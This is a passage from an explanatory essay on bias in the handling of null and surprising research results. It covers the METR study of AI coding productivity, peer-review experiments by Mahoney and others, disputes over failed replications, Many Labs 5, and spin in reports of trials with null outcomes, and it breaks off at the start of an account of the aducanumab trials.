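Training has done better in at least one realistic setting. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate business students a single session with a computer game designed to reduce confirmation bias. The students played it before or after solving a business case in one of their courses, and nobody told them the two were connected. The case resembled the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the favoured hypothesis.

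That is a relative reduction, and the course timetable rather than random assignment determined who trained first. Still, the students had to apply the training to an unfamiliar problem without a reminder, much as a researcher would, though they didn't have a year of their own work at stake.

Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. A research team could use the same grid for a null result, with "tutoring doesn't work", "bad luck" and "wrong answer key" as the columns.

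Controlled tests give little reason to rely on the method. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem whose right answer the researchers could calculate. Analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to British intelligence staff and found that it did not reduce confirmation bias. One plausible problem is that a grid of inconsistencies doesn't show when evidence is consistent with two explanations but strongly favours one.

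None of these experiments had researchers review their own unexpected results. Ferman and Finamor's applicants came closer, since they checked their own code, but nobody gave them a procedure to follow. Therefore, only argument, not direct experimental evidence, supports recording the result first, deciding which checks to run, estimating the size of each fault and deciding when to stop looking for faults. Ivan Oransky, who helps run the website Retraction Watch, told Nautilus that he had seen no good solutions for motivated reasoning among scientists.

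### METR's unexpected slowdown

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, faced this situation in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They finished 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models that are now long out of date.

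The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues had recorded all these forecasts before the result, so nobody could claim to have expected it. They then listed 21 possible explanations and looked for evidence on each, using interviews, 143 hours of labelled screen recordings and analyses of subsets of the data. These were some of their checks on the experiment itself:

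| Suspected fault | How it could make AI look slow | Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks | programmers abandon hard tasks when they can't use AI | keep only programmers who finished all their assigned tasks | 21% |
| Inaccurate time reports | programmers overstate time spent with AI or understate it without | use the length of screen recordings | 25%, against 24% from reports on the same tasks |
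| Unfamiliar editor | programmers lose time learning Cursor | keep only those who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Missing review times | the filled-in times favour tasks without AI | add an hour to one group's unreviewed tasks and nothing to the other's, then reverse this | 14% and 23% |

This is close to the third step of the procedure. Each suspected fault would push the result in a particular direction, and each check shows roughly how far the fault could have moved it. Direction alone is enough to rule out some faults as explanations. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast* that if programmers had secretly used AI on forbidden tasks, or ignored it on permitted ones, the two sets of tasks would have become more alike, which could hide a speedup but couldn't create a slowdown.

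The checks have limits because results from small subsets are unstable. When Becker and colleagues kept only the programmers who had finished all the tasks assigned to be done without AI, even if they had left other tasks unfinished, the slowdown jumped to 42%. They warn readers not to rely on any single subset.

The researchers judged that five of the 21 explanations probably contributed, that the evidence was unclear on ten, and that six probably didn't contribute. The five likely explanations are all reasons why AI might really have slowed these programmers down, such as unreliable code, huge projects and the programmers' own expertise. Of the ten possible faults in the experiment, the researchers rejected five and left five open. This split could reflect a bias towards their own result, but they published the open faults too, including the possibility that programmers chose to do their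 AI tasks when they were more tired.

The decision to search was also one-sided. Becker and colleagues say they investigated the 21 explanations because the result was surprising, and they might have investigated far fewer after a 24% speedup. But the extra scrutiny did not lead them to downplay the result. METR (2025) describes how the team considered leading with "developers overestimate speedup", which it thought was sturdier and more likely to hold elsewhere, but decided that this would not do justice to the slowdown it had measured, partly because the slowdown was in tension with its own earlier work on how quickly AI was improving.

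### What the critics found

Recht (2025) raised the statistical objections in *Are developers finally out of a job*. The programmers chose the order of their tasks, and work on one task can affect the next through practice or fatigue, so the two conditions differed in more than the coin flip. Recht also thought the error bars relied on a plainly untrue model, which assumed the same proportional effect for everyone, and he wanted METR to release the raw data, which it later did. These are good objections, and Recht would have had the same ones if the study had found a speedup. He described METR's analysis as no better or worse than most quantitative social science.

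The suspicion that got the most attention was that the programmers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Willison suggested in a blog post that AI coding tools have a steep learning curve. He also quoted a reply from Nate Rush, one of the researchers, who said that before METR found the slowdown, most outside reviewers' only worry about experience was whether the programmers could write good prompts. Some earlier studies had found a speedup among people with similar or less experience with their tools.

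That second point applies the fourth step to someone else's doubts. If inexperience is a reason to set aside the slowdown, it is also a reason to think the earlier studies understated the benefits of AI, and the critic needs to explain why inexperienced users were faster in those studies but slower in this one. The expert forecasters also knew about the programmers' experience. According to AI Engineer, which hosted a talk by Becker, some forecasters expected smaller gains because of the programmers' skill or the size of the projects, but they did not stress familiarity with the tool.

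An objection raised after the result arrives can still be right. Many readers found the learning-curve explanation convincing, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, was partly persuaded by it, arguing that such a surprising result called for a search for flaws. But he noted that programmers didn't seem to improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The only sign of a learning curve came from the tasks of a single programmer with more than 50 hours' experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and in fact had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this person down, and combining the two programmers' data brought the estimated speedup to about zero. Becker and colleagues added the correction in a footnote.

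A participant who posts as Ruby reported a more serious fault in the trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, they wrote that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. A commenter replied that this sounded like searching for reasons to dismiss the study. Another admitted to having predicted wrongly, and wrote that "it feels bad to try to explain away the results", though they wanted to.

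Ruby may well have been looking for reasons to discount the result, but this one was real. Withheld tasks would make AI look less useful than it was across a programmer's whole workload. If the withheld tasks were as long as the others and made up a fifth of all the work, AI would have had to cut their time by 76% to cancel the 19% slowdown. If they made up a third, 38% would have been enough. Nobody measured the share, so Ruby's suspicion remains unresolved.

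### What the 2026 follow-up changed

METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These results fit the view that AI had improved, but METR declined to rely on them. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part, and one person completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

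METR had better evidence for its explanation of a disappointingly small speedup than the tutoring team had for its explanation about the late school. METR had asked the programmers, who described the fault themselves, and the direction of the bias was clear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate the size of the bias. It started from an overall speedup of 6% and got to about 20% with assumptions deliberately tilted towards large gains. That gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks and people could matter, though not how much they did.

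The follow-up shows that a fault Becker and colleagues could not assess in the first trial was bad enough to spoil the second. It doesn't show that the 2025 finding of a slowdown was wrong, because the tools, the pay and most of the participants had changed. METR responded by planning different experiments, such as ones with fixed tasks or shorter, more intensive sessions, which seems a better use of its time than arguing further over the old data.

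### Asking someone who has not followed the work

A colleague who hasn't spent a year on tutoring has less reason to protect it. The team could give this person the plan, the data and the program, but not its own explanation of the result. If the colleague writes down objections before learning the result, the team can later tell which doubts arose only after seeing it. METR's reviewers did something like this by accident, so Rush could say that they had worried about prompting and not about Cursor. Celniker's blinded ratings are the main evidence that it matters whether people raise objections before or after they learn the result.

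Code review, in which a second programmer reads the analysis program, is routine in software companies, but the problems it finds are often not the kind that worry a research team. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius (2009) classified more than 700 defects that reviewers had found in industrial and student code, and about 75% concerned how easy the code was to understand or change, not what it did. A reviewer could tidy the tutoring analysis code and never notice that the scanner had used the wrong answer key. Asking the reviewer for a specific check, such as calculating the gain independently from the raw scores, probably helps, although this too is a matter of judgement.

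An AI system can also act as the fresh reader. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system of AI agents in which one agent checks another's experiment. The checker receives the hypothesis, the plan, the files from the experiment and the criteria for judging it, but not the other agent's reasoning. It answers pass, partial or fail. Positive and negative conclusions both need a pass, and anything less sends the work back for diagnosis, revision or another run.

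In a test on searching satellite images by caption, an audit confirmed 5 problems in this system's research, compared with 11 to 27 in the work of four other AI research systems. The system's developers ran the comparison. The systems also differ in how they plan experiments and write code, so the comparison doesn't show how many problems the fresh reviewer prevented. A fairer test would run the same system with and without the reviewer's access to the earlier reasoning.

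AI reviewers make it easy to run a check that is nearly impossible with people. The team can give the same files to two copies of a model, each without access to the other's review, telling one that tutored pupils gained 0.8 points and the other that they gained six, with the tables altered to match. If only the copy given the null result flags the late school, the objection is partly due to the result. If both flag it, the team should take the objection more seriously. If neither mentions the answer key, the team has learned not to rely on the reviewer to catch that problem. This applies Lord, Lepper and Preston's question to a reviewer that has no record of its answer for the opposite result. The idea is untested, though, and a model that has the true scores might detect the altered tables.

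## When others judge the result: peer review and disputed replications

The tutoring team has finished its checks and sends its null result to a journal. The editor asks two or three outside researchers whether the paper deserves publication. The result can affect how these reviewers judge the method, even though they haven't spent a year on tutoring as the team has. They usually read the method and the result together, and in several experiments the result changed how many faults reviewers found in the method.

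### The same method with different results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short paper to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The paper described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest in the puzzles. Behaviourists often used rewards and mostly denied that they had this effect. Every reviewer got the same introduction and method. In one version, the rewarded children stayed the most interested. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph so that they were the least interested. Other reviewers got ambiguous results or none at all.

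The paper also contained a slip that Mahoney had overlooked. It said that the experimenters had divided eight children into threes, which is impossible, and the tables showed twelve children. Sixty-seven reviewers replied, rating the paper on scales from 0 to 6:

| Version | Reviewers | Method | Recommendation | Noticed the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result favours behaviourism | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
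| Result counts against it | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No result | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous result, favourable discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous result, unfavourable discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

One reviewer of the favourable version called the paper "a very fine study", while a reviewer of the unfavourable version wrote that "there are so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin.

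The result about the slip is the most striking but rests on weak evidence. The percentages come from 3 of 12 reviewers compared with 10 of 14, a difference that only just reaches significance (p = 0.047), and Mahoney had not planned the comparison. In the ambiguous versions, reviewers caught the slip less often when the discussion went against behaviourism, which doesn't fit the pattern. The difference in method ratings is better evidence because Mahoney had planned to look for it, though it also rests on 26 people. The reviewers hardly agreed with one another about the method, with an agreement of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect. They had predicted 0.69.

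Emerson and colleagues, including the orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold, published a much larger test in 2010. They wrote two versions of a paper about an invented trial in which all patients received antibiotics before an operation and half received them for another 24 hours afterwards. One version reported that one treatment worked better, and the other reported no difference. The team planted the same five errors in both and sent them to 238 reviewers at two journals, of whom 210 replied.

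| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the method | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Reviewers found twice as many errors in the no-difference paper as in the positive one, but they still missed more than four-fifths of them. As in Ferman and Finamor's job test, careless checking was a bigger problem than selective checking. The preference for positive results also varied between the two journals. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, 98% of reviewers at one journal recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the no-difference version. At the other journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment used one paper in one specialty, and the reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript that year.

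The two experiments measured different things. Both of Mahoney's clear-cut versions reported an effect, but one contradicted what the reviewers believed. Leopold's team chose a question that divided surgeons, so its reviewers may have disliked the null result without finding it unexpected.

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists short descriptions of invented studies, varying whether the result was null and what experts had predicted. In one study, a grant raised college completion by either 1.1 percentage points (the null version) or 6.6, with a standard error of 2.9 in both cases. The economists thought the null versions were 14 percentage points less likely to be published and rated their quality about a third of a standard deviation lower. When experts had predicted a large effect, the gap in expected publication grew by another 6 points.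 The null result's quality rating did not clearly change, although the data do not rule out a moderate drop. Only 3.4% of the economists invited took part, and none of them was reviewing a real paper.

In a second experiment, younger economists rated null estimates as much less precise than significant ones, although the standard error was the same. The description stated the precision, so their ratings can't be justified by the Bayesian defence of Koehler's scientists, which is that a surprising result may point to an unmentioned fault.

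Other evidence suggests a weaker bias. Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz slipped an invented abstract into the submissions for a psychology conference. Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the 127 reviewers scored the version with a significant result about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.039). The bias was even weaker in real editorial decisions. *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where Leopold's team found the larger gap, accepted 23.0% of 235 submitted manuscripts with nonpositive findings and 21.3% of 620 with positive ones. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* also found no significant difference among submitted manuscripts, though its estimate was slightly in favour of positive results (an odds ratio of 1.30, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.96).

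Equal acceptance rates for null and positive results don't rule out bias, because researchers may submit a null result only when the study is unusually good, and a fair journal would then accept null results at a higher rate. Many null results never reach a reviewer. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) cites a study that followed a known set of survey experiments and found that researchers admitted to abandoning the "unsuccessful" ones themselves.

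### Reviewing a paper without its results

Results-blind review hides the result from reviewers until they have judged the rest of the paper. The journal BMC Psychology did this in two stages. Reviewers first read the manuscript without its results or discussion, and the editor accepted it in principle or rejected it. The reviewers then read the complete paper, but only to check that the results and conclusions did not depart unjustifiably from the stated question and method. Researchers who submit to this kind of review, unlike those who submit a Registered Report, have usually finished the experiment and know what they found. They could still drop the late school and write a method section that presents eleven schools as the original plan.

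Mahoney's study offers some support for hiding results from reviewers. Reviewers who saw no result gave an average recommendation of 3.4, close to the 3.2 for the favourable result and well above the 1.8 for the unfavourable one, so hiding the result would have helped the unfavourable paper most. However, several of the reviewers who saw no result complained about reading half an article, and Mahoney pointed out that hiding the result would not make reviewers agree about the method.

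Journals have since tried reviewing real papers without their results. *Comparative Political Studies* invited such submissions for a special issue and received 19. The editors rejected eight without review, one author withdrew, and three of the ten papers that went to reviewers were accepted. Findley and colleagues, who edited the issue, thought the reviews were better than usual and paid more attention to theory and design. One pair of authors showed how slightly different analyses would have changed their findings, information that few people volunteer when a reviewer might use it against them.

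But the reviewers and authors had great trouble deciding what a null result would mean. This is partly a planning problem. If a team has written down which results would count against its prediction, as the tutoring team did with its four-point gain, reviewers can judge that rule before they see the result.

Button, Clark and colleagues reported early figures from BMC Psychology's pilot of results-blind review in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*. Authors had agreed to take part for 14 of 50 submitted articles. The six papers with a first decision had waited 46 days on average, compared with 82 for ordinary submissions. The journal ended the pilot in 2020 and went back to reviewing complete papers. Michael Findley told Retraction Watch in *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016) that the editors of *Comparative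 Political Studies* did not plan to keep results-blind review either. The *Journal of Development Economics* did make its version permanent.

Neither pilot had a comparison group, so they show that journals can review papers this way, but not that it reduces bias. A proper test would randomly assign submissions to one kind of review or the other. *The present and future of peer review* explains that this is difficult because authors and journals have to consent, and those who do may not be typical. For now, the better evidence for hiding results from reviewers comes from experiments such as Mahoney's and Celniker's.

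### Mitchell's case against failed replications

The dispute becomes public when another team repeats a published experiment, does not find the effect, and is accused by the original researchers of doing the work badly. Jason Mitchell, a Harvard psychologist, turned this complaint into a general argument in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications* (2014), where he held that unsuccessful experiments have no meaningful scientific value.

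An experiment works only if many things go right, and a published method mentions few of them. Following the method therefore doesn't guarantee the result, just as following a recipe doesn't guarantee the dish in the photograph. In Mitchell's brain-imaging laboratory, researchers plead with participants not to sneeze or wiggle a foot, and check that they aren't cold and can see the edges of the screen. He admits that he once analysed a dozen copies of the same images instead of a different set for each person. He thinks mistakes like these usually hide an effect, so a success suggests that the experimenter avoided them, while a failure may mean only that somebody made a mistake.

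Real effects have also looked unreliable for years. Early brain-imaging studies often failed to detect hippocampal activity during memory tasks, although studies of brain damage had already shown that memory depends on the hippocampus. Researchers eventually learned that only certain tasks activate it strongly enough to detect. Mitchell also suspects replicators of bias. When an experiment fails, scientists normally ask what they did wrong, but replicators ask what the original authors did wrong, which suggests to him that they never believed in the effect. His warning is fair, because someone who expects a replication to fail may not look hard for the reason it did.

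How much we can learn from a failed replication depends on how often replicators botch the work. Suppose a sound replication of a real effect succeeds 95% of the time, while a botched replication, or any replication of an effect that doesn't exist, succeeds 2.5% of the time by chance.

| Replications botched | Real effects that replicate | How many times likelier a failure is if the effect isn't real |
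|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 19.5 |
| 10% | 86% | 6.8 |
| 32% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 49% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 12% | 1.1 |

Mitchell's argument needs a rate of botched replications close to the one in the bottom row. The Brazilian project, where nearly a third of the completed replications failed on method, shows that botched work is common, but at that rate a failure still favours "no effect" by almost three to one. If replicators botched 90% of their attempts, hardly anything would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that about 49% of 164 papers did. On these assumptions, the replicators botched at most about half of their attempts, even if every original finding was true. Five independent failures at that rate would still favour "no effect" by about 25 to 1. But replications that use a delicate method such as brain imaging may be botched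 more often than average, and five laboratories that share a bad protocol are not independent.

Mitchell would not count even the five. He compares an effect to a black swan, since one sighting refutes the claim that all swans are white and no number of white swans can cancel it. But a significant difference between two groups is harder to check than the colour of a swan, because it may be due to chance or a mistake. Mistakes can hide effects, but they can also create them, as the 99s did in the job test and the loose fibre did for OPERA. By Mitchell's rule, no number of failed replications could count against Daryl Bem's evidence that people sense the future.

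Mitchell does accept that doubters can refute a finding by explaining how the original result came about, for instance by identifying a fault in its method. This asks too much if the result was a fluke, because there may be no fault to identify. Mitchell agrees that flexible analysis has produced spurious findings, and he supports specifying designs in advance. But he concedes that this won't remove the false findings already in print, and it is hard to see what would without failed replications. Most psychologists seem to disagree with him in practice, judging by how far McDiarmid's participants changed their minds after replications.

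### Testing a hidden difference

The original researchers can also accept that the replicators were competent but argue that the two studies differed in some way that matters. Psychologists call such a difference a hidden moderator. Perhaps the first tutoring trial used experienced teachers and the second used university students. This explanation could easily be true, but it is always available as an excuse because no two trials have the same pupils, town and year.

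The claim becomes testable if its supporters commit themselves:

1. They name the difference and predict how large the gain should be with and without it.
2. They check whether earlier successes also had experienced teachers. If some used students, the explanation is already in trouble.
3. Someone runs both versions at the same time, assigning pupils at random to teachers, students or no tutoring.
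4. The analysts compare the two gains with each other. A significant gain in one version and a nonsignificant gain in the other is not enough, because the gains may be nearly the same.

The last step takes more pupils than people tend to expect. Suppose researchers test each version in a separate trial the size of the original. The standard error of each gain is 1.4 points, so the standard error of the difference between them is 1.4 × √2, or about 2 points. If teachers add four points and students add none, the comparison will detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. If the original authors are right, they also have to narrow their claim from "tutoring works" to "tutoring by experienced teachers works".

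### Many Labs 5

In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and Baranski (2020) applied this kind of test to ten disputed replications from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which had repeated 100 published studies. According to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, 97% of the originals had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one in the same direction. In the ten disputed cases, the original authors had expressed concerns about the replication's design before anyone collected data. Only one of these ten replications had produced a significant effect, which seemed to support those concerns.

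The organisers rewrote each protocol to follow the experts' advice more closely. According to the Center for Open Science, they then submitted it to a journal, addressed the reviewers' comments until the editor accepted it, and preregistered it. Several laboratories ran both the old and the revised protocols so that the organisers could compare them. In one study, people who had seen words related to action were expected to do more on a later mental test. The Association for Psychological Science notes that the old protocol used paid workers online, while the revised one brought undergraduates into a laboratory.

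The samples were large, with a median of about 1,280 people per study compared with 76 in the originals. These were the median effects, expressed as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Study | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| Old protocol, run again | 0.04 |
| Revised protocol | 0.05 |

Having experts revise the protocols made almost no difference. Two formal analyses found no robust evidence that it helped, according to the University of Bamberg (2020). If bad protocols had prevented effects of around 0.37 from appearing, the revised protocols should have produced a good part of those effects.

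Combining the original studies with all three sets of replications gives a median correlation of 0.07, about a fifth of the original 0.37. A simple study needs about 55 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, but about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.07. With 76 people, it would detect the smaller correlation only about 9% of the time. So even where the effects are real, the original studies were probably too small to detect them without a good deal of luck, and journals that prefer significant results would have published the studies that happened to detect them.

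Ten studies can't show that complaints about protocols are never right. The revision could have helped in one study without changing the median much, and Mitchell could answer that even a good written protocol doesn't pass on a laboratory's unwritten skills. But these complaints were more credible than most, because the original authors had made them before seeing the replication fail. A complaint made only afterwards deserves less trust, unless it comes with a test.

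### Agreeing on the test beforehand

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what each outcome would mean, often with help from a neutral third person. Neither side can easily blame the method afterwards, because both chose it.

In a well-known case from 1988, two researchers with conflicting results worked together to find out why they differed. The psychologist Gary Latham had found that people worked about as well towards assigned goals as towards goals they had helped to set, while Miriam Erez had found that assigned goals worked worse. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed a series of experiments and found that much of the conflict came from a hidden difference in how the experimenter assigned the goal. Erez had given brief instructions, while Latham had explained the reason for the goal. All three published the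 answer together, and neither of the earlier sets of results had to be a mistake.

Agreeing on a test in advance doesn't always settle a dispute. In 2001 Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, tested why people often judge "bank teller and feminist" more likely than "bank teller" alone. Hertwig blamed the wording of the question. They both agreed on new wordings and made their predictions. People still made the error with some of the new wordings, and the two men interpreted the results differently, though readers could at least see what each had predicted.

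*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes how a panel of 29 experts reviewed the protocol for a replication of Bem's experiment on sensing the future. Fifteen thought Bem's original results showed extrasensory perception and fourteen did not. After two rounds of review, they agreed that the protocol was of high quality and secure against questionable research practices. Participants then guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance and the 53.07% Bem had reported. A believer can still propose a hidden difference between the two studies, but it would be awkward to call the replication incompetent.

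The support for adversarial collaboration comes from cases like these, without a comparison to disputes that researchers handled in the usual way. People who agree to work with an opponent may also be more willing than most to change their minds. Many Labs 5 did compare replications with and without expert review of the protocol, and found that review didn't make failed effects replicate. That result doesn't show whether review prevents quarrels.

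### Showing the original authors blinded data

An agreed protocol doesn't cover surprises in the data. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, describe what happened when they repeated six online experiments for a larger project. The original authors had the chance to comment on the plans beforehand. Five replications initially failed, and three of those led to long exchanges:

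- Adam Morris and colleagues, whose experiment was about theft and punishment, found a coding error in their own original analysis, which the replication had copied. Correcting it left their published conclusion intact but changed the replication from a failure to a success.
- Jillian Jordan and colleagues objected to the data. The replicators had accidentally collected them twice and set aside the first batch without looking at the results. In the second batch, only 11% of participants answered every comprehension question correctly, compared with 17% in the first and 29% in the original study. The effect was significant in the first batch. It was also significant in the second if one kept only people who had answered everything correctly, but that same filter made the original study's effect nonsignificant.
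- Crystal Reeck and colleagues found serious mistakes in the replicators' code for preparing the data. After fixing them, the two sides still disagreed about whom to exclude. The original authors' rules removed nearly half the participants, but the result was not significant under either set of rules.

All these objections had some substance, including the one that reversed a result, so dismissing them as excuses would have been wrong. But the original authors raised most of their points after learning that their effects had failed to replicate, and nobody knows whether they would have searched the code as carefully if the replications had succeeded.

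Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen therefore propose an extra step between collecting the data and revealing the result. The replicators shuffle the outcome, as in analysis blinding, and send the original authors the shuffled data and the finished code. The authors can check the code, comprehension scores and exclusions, and ask for changes, before anyone knows which changes would favor the original finding. Jordan's team could have argued for the first batch on quality alone, and Reeck's could have defended its exclusion rules without seeming to protect its finding.

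Blinding the data is a sensible idea, but nobody has tried it in these disputes. Rachel Heyard, who reviewed the article, pointed out that it did not test whether blinding makes such collaborations more productive, and the authors softened their title and conclusions. The reviews are public in Collabra: Psychology's *Peer Review and Communication History* (2025). Morris's team might also have missed the coding error if their data had been blinded. The shuffled version would have contained the error, but without a disappointing result they might not have looked so closely.

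Morris, the other reviewer, recommended publication. He added that blinding would not have settled his biggest disagreement with the replicators. He thought workers on the website where the replicators recruited participants had become much less reliable since his original study, and that the planned checks would not screen out enough bad data. He had said so before the replicators registered their design, and they had gone ahead anyway.

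## Interpreting and reporting a trial that failed

Many readers of the tutoring team's paper will read only the abstract. After correcting the answer key, the team found a gain of 1.0 points, but it had predicted 4. It can report every number correctly and still write an abstract that makes tutoring look like a partial success.

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reports that stress a treatment's benefits although the main outcome showed no significant difference, or that distract readers from that outcome. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues defined it this way in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). Their definition applies whatever the motive, so it includes reports by researchers who sincerely believe in the treatment.

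### Making a null result look better

Suppose the pupils had also taken a reading test before the trial. The team could then write any of these sentences truthfully:

| Sentence in the abstract | What the team leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Tutored pupils improved by 5 points (p < 0.001)." | Untutored pupils improved by 4. |
| "Tutoring increased school attendance (p = 0.03)." | The team measured six other secondary outcomes, and none of them changed. |
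| "Tutored girls scored 4 points higher than other girls (p = 0.04)." | Tutored boys scored 2 points lower than other boys, and the team had looked at several more subgroups. |
| "Pupils who attended at least 50 sessions outscored untutored pupils by 4 points." | Pupils who turn up to nearly everything may read better anyway. |
| "A longer program may be needed to show the full benefit." | The trial gave no good evidence of any benefit. |

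The first sentence is probably the most misleading, because its p-value is so impressive. Ten-year-olds get better at reading over twenty weeks with or without a tutor, and in a group of 240 almost any improvement will be statistically significant. Reporting improvement within one group is also a common trick. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* examined 51 abstracts of trials with null main outcomes and found spin in 40. In the results sections, 11 stressed a change within one group, eight a secondary outcome and only one a subgroup.

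Boutron and colleagues read 72 reports from one month in 2006 of trials with null main outcomes. They found spin in 18% of the titles, and in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the full papers. Later counts are similar. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that manual audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of null trials, depending on the medical field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 14 of 22 blood-cancer trials that missed their main outcome, compared with 9 of 46 that met it.

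These percentages depend on judgement, because someone has to decide when an optimistic sentence becomes a distortion. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 such audits and found spin in a median of about 60% of abstracts of null trials, but estimates for trials of all kinds ranged from 10% to 84%. The audits also cover different fields and use different definitions, so they can't show whether spin has become more or less common since 2006.

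Registering a trial doesn't reliably prevent spin. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials with null main outcomes, spin appeared in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance and 17 of the 26 never registered. Spin was less common in the registered trials, but the difference could easily be chance. Researchers can also change the main outcome after registration, and readers may not notice unless they compare the paper with the registry. *Prevalence of prospective registration and primary outcome discrepancies* found substantial changes to the main outcome in 24 of 69 trials that were registered in advance and published in 2024.

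Spin affects expert readers, though not enormously. In a 2014 experiment described in *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Boutron and colleagues rewrote abstracts of cancer trials with null main outcomes to remove the spin, then randomly gave 300 clinicians one version or the other. Clinicians who read the original rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.9 for the rewritten version. But they also thought the trial was less rigorous, so they may have noticed something wrong with the abstract but still believed some of it. *Caught in the Web of Words* tested 22 language models, all now old, on similar abstracts and found them more susceptible than the clinicians, although the models could generally recognise spin when asked to look for it.

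### Results that nobody writes up

A team can also avoid reporting a null result by never writing the paper. This is usually hard to study because nobody knows how many experiments researchers have abandoned. In *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments from a US program that reviews proposals and runs the accepted ones on representative samples of Americans. This gave them a full list of experiments that had all passed the same review.

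EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary for journal editors, reports that about 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with about 20% of those with null results. Most of this gap arose before papers reached journals, because researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one.

Franco and colleagues asked the researchers why, and 26 gave detailed answers. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result was unpublishable, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Those two look like cases of repeating an experiment until it works. The fifteen who gave up are harder to blame, since reviewers do seem to prefer positive results, but a researcher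 who expects rejection and never submits can't find out whether the expectation was right.

### Aducanumab: one drug, two trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The drug company Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, called EMERGE and ENGAGE. (The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, calls them Studies 302 and 301.) In each trial, researchers randomly assigned about 1,640 patients in the early stages of the disease to a placebo, a low dose or a high dose for eighteen months. The main outcome was the change on an 18-point scale of memory, thinking and daily life, where higher scores are worse.

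Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, described the history in a memo (Dunn, 2021). Biogen had planned a check for futility once about half the patients had been enrolled long enough to finish. For each trial and dose, an independent committee would calculate the chance of a significant benefit, assuming that the remaining patients would respond like the average patient in the two trials combined. If every chance was below 20%, the trials would count as futile. Both trials met this criterion, and Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was stopping them.

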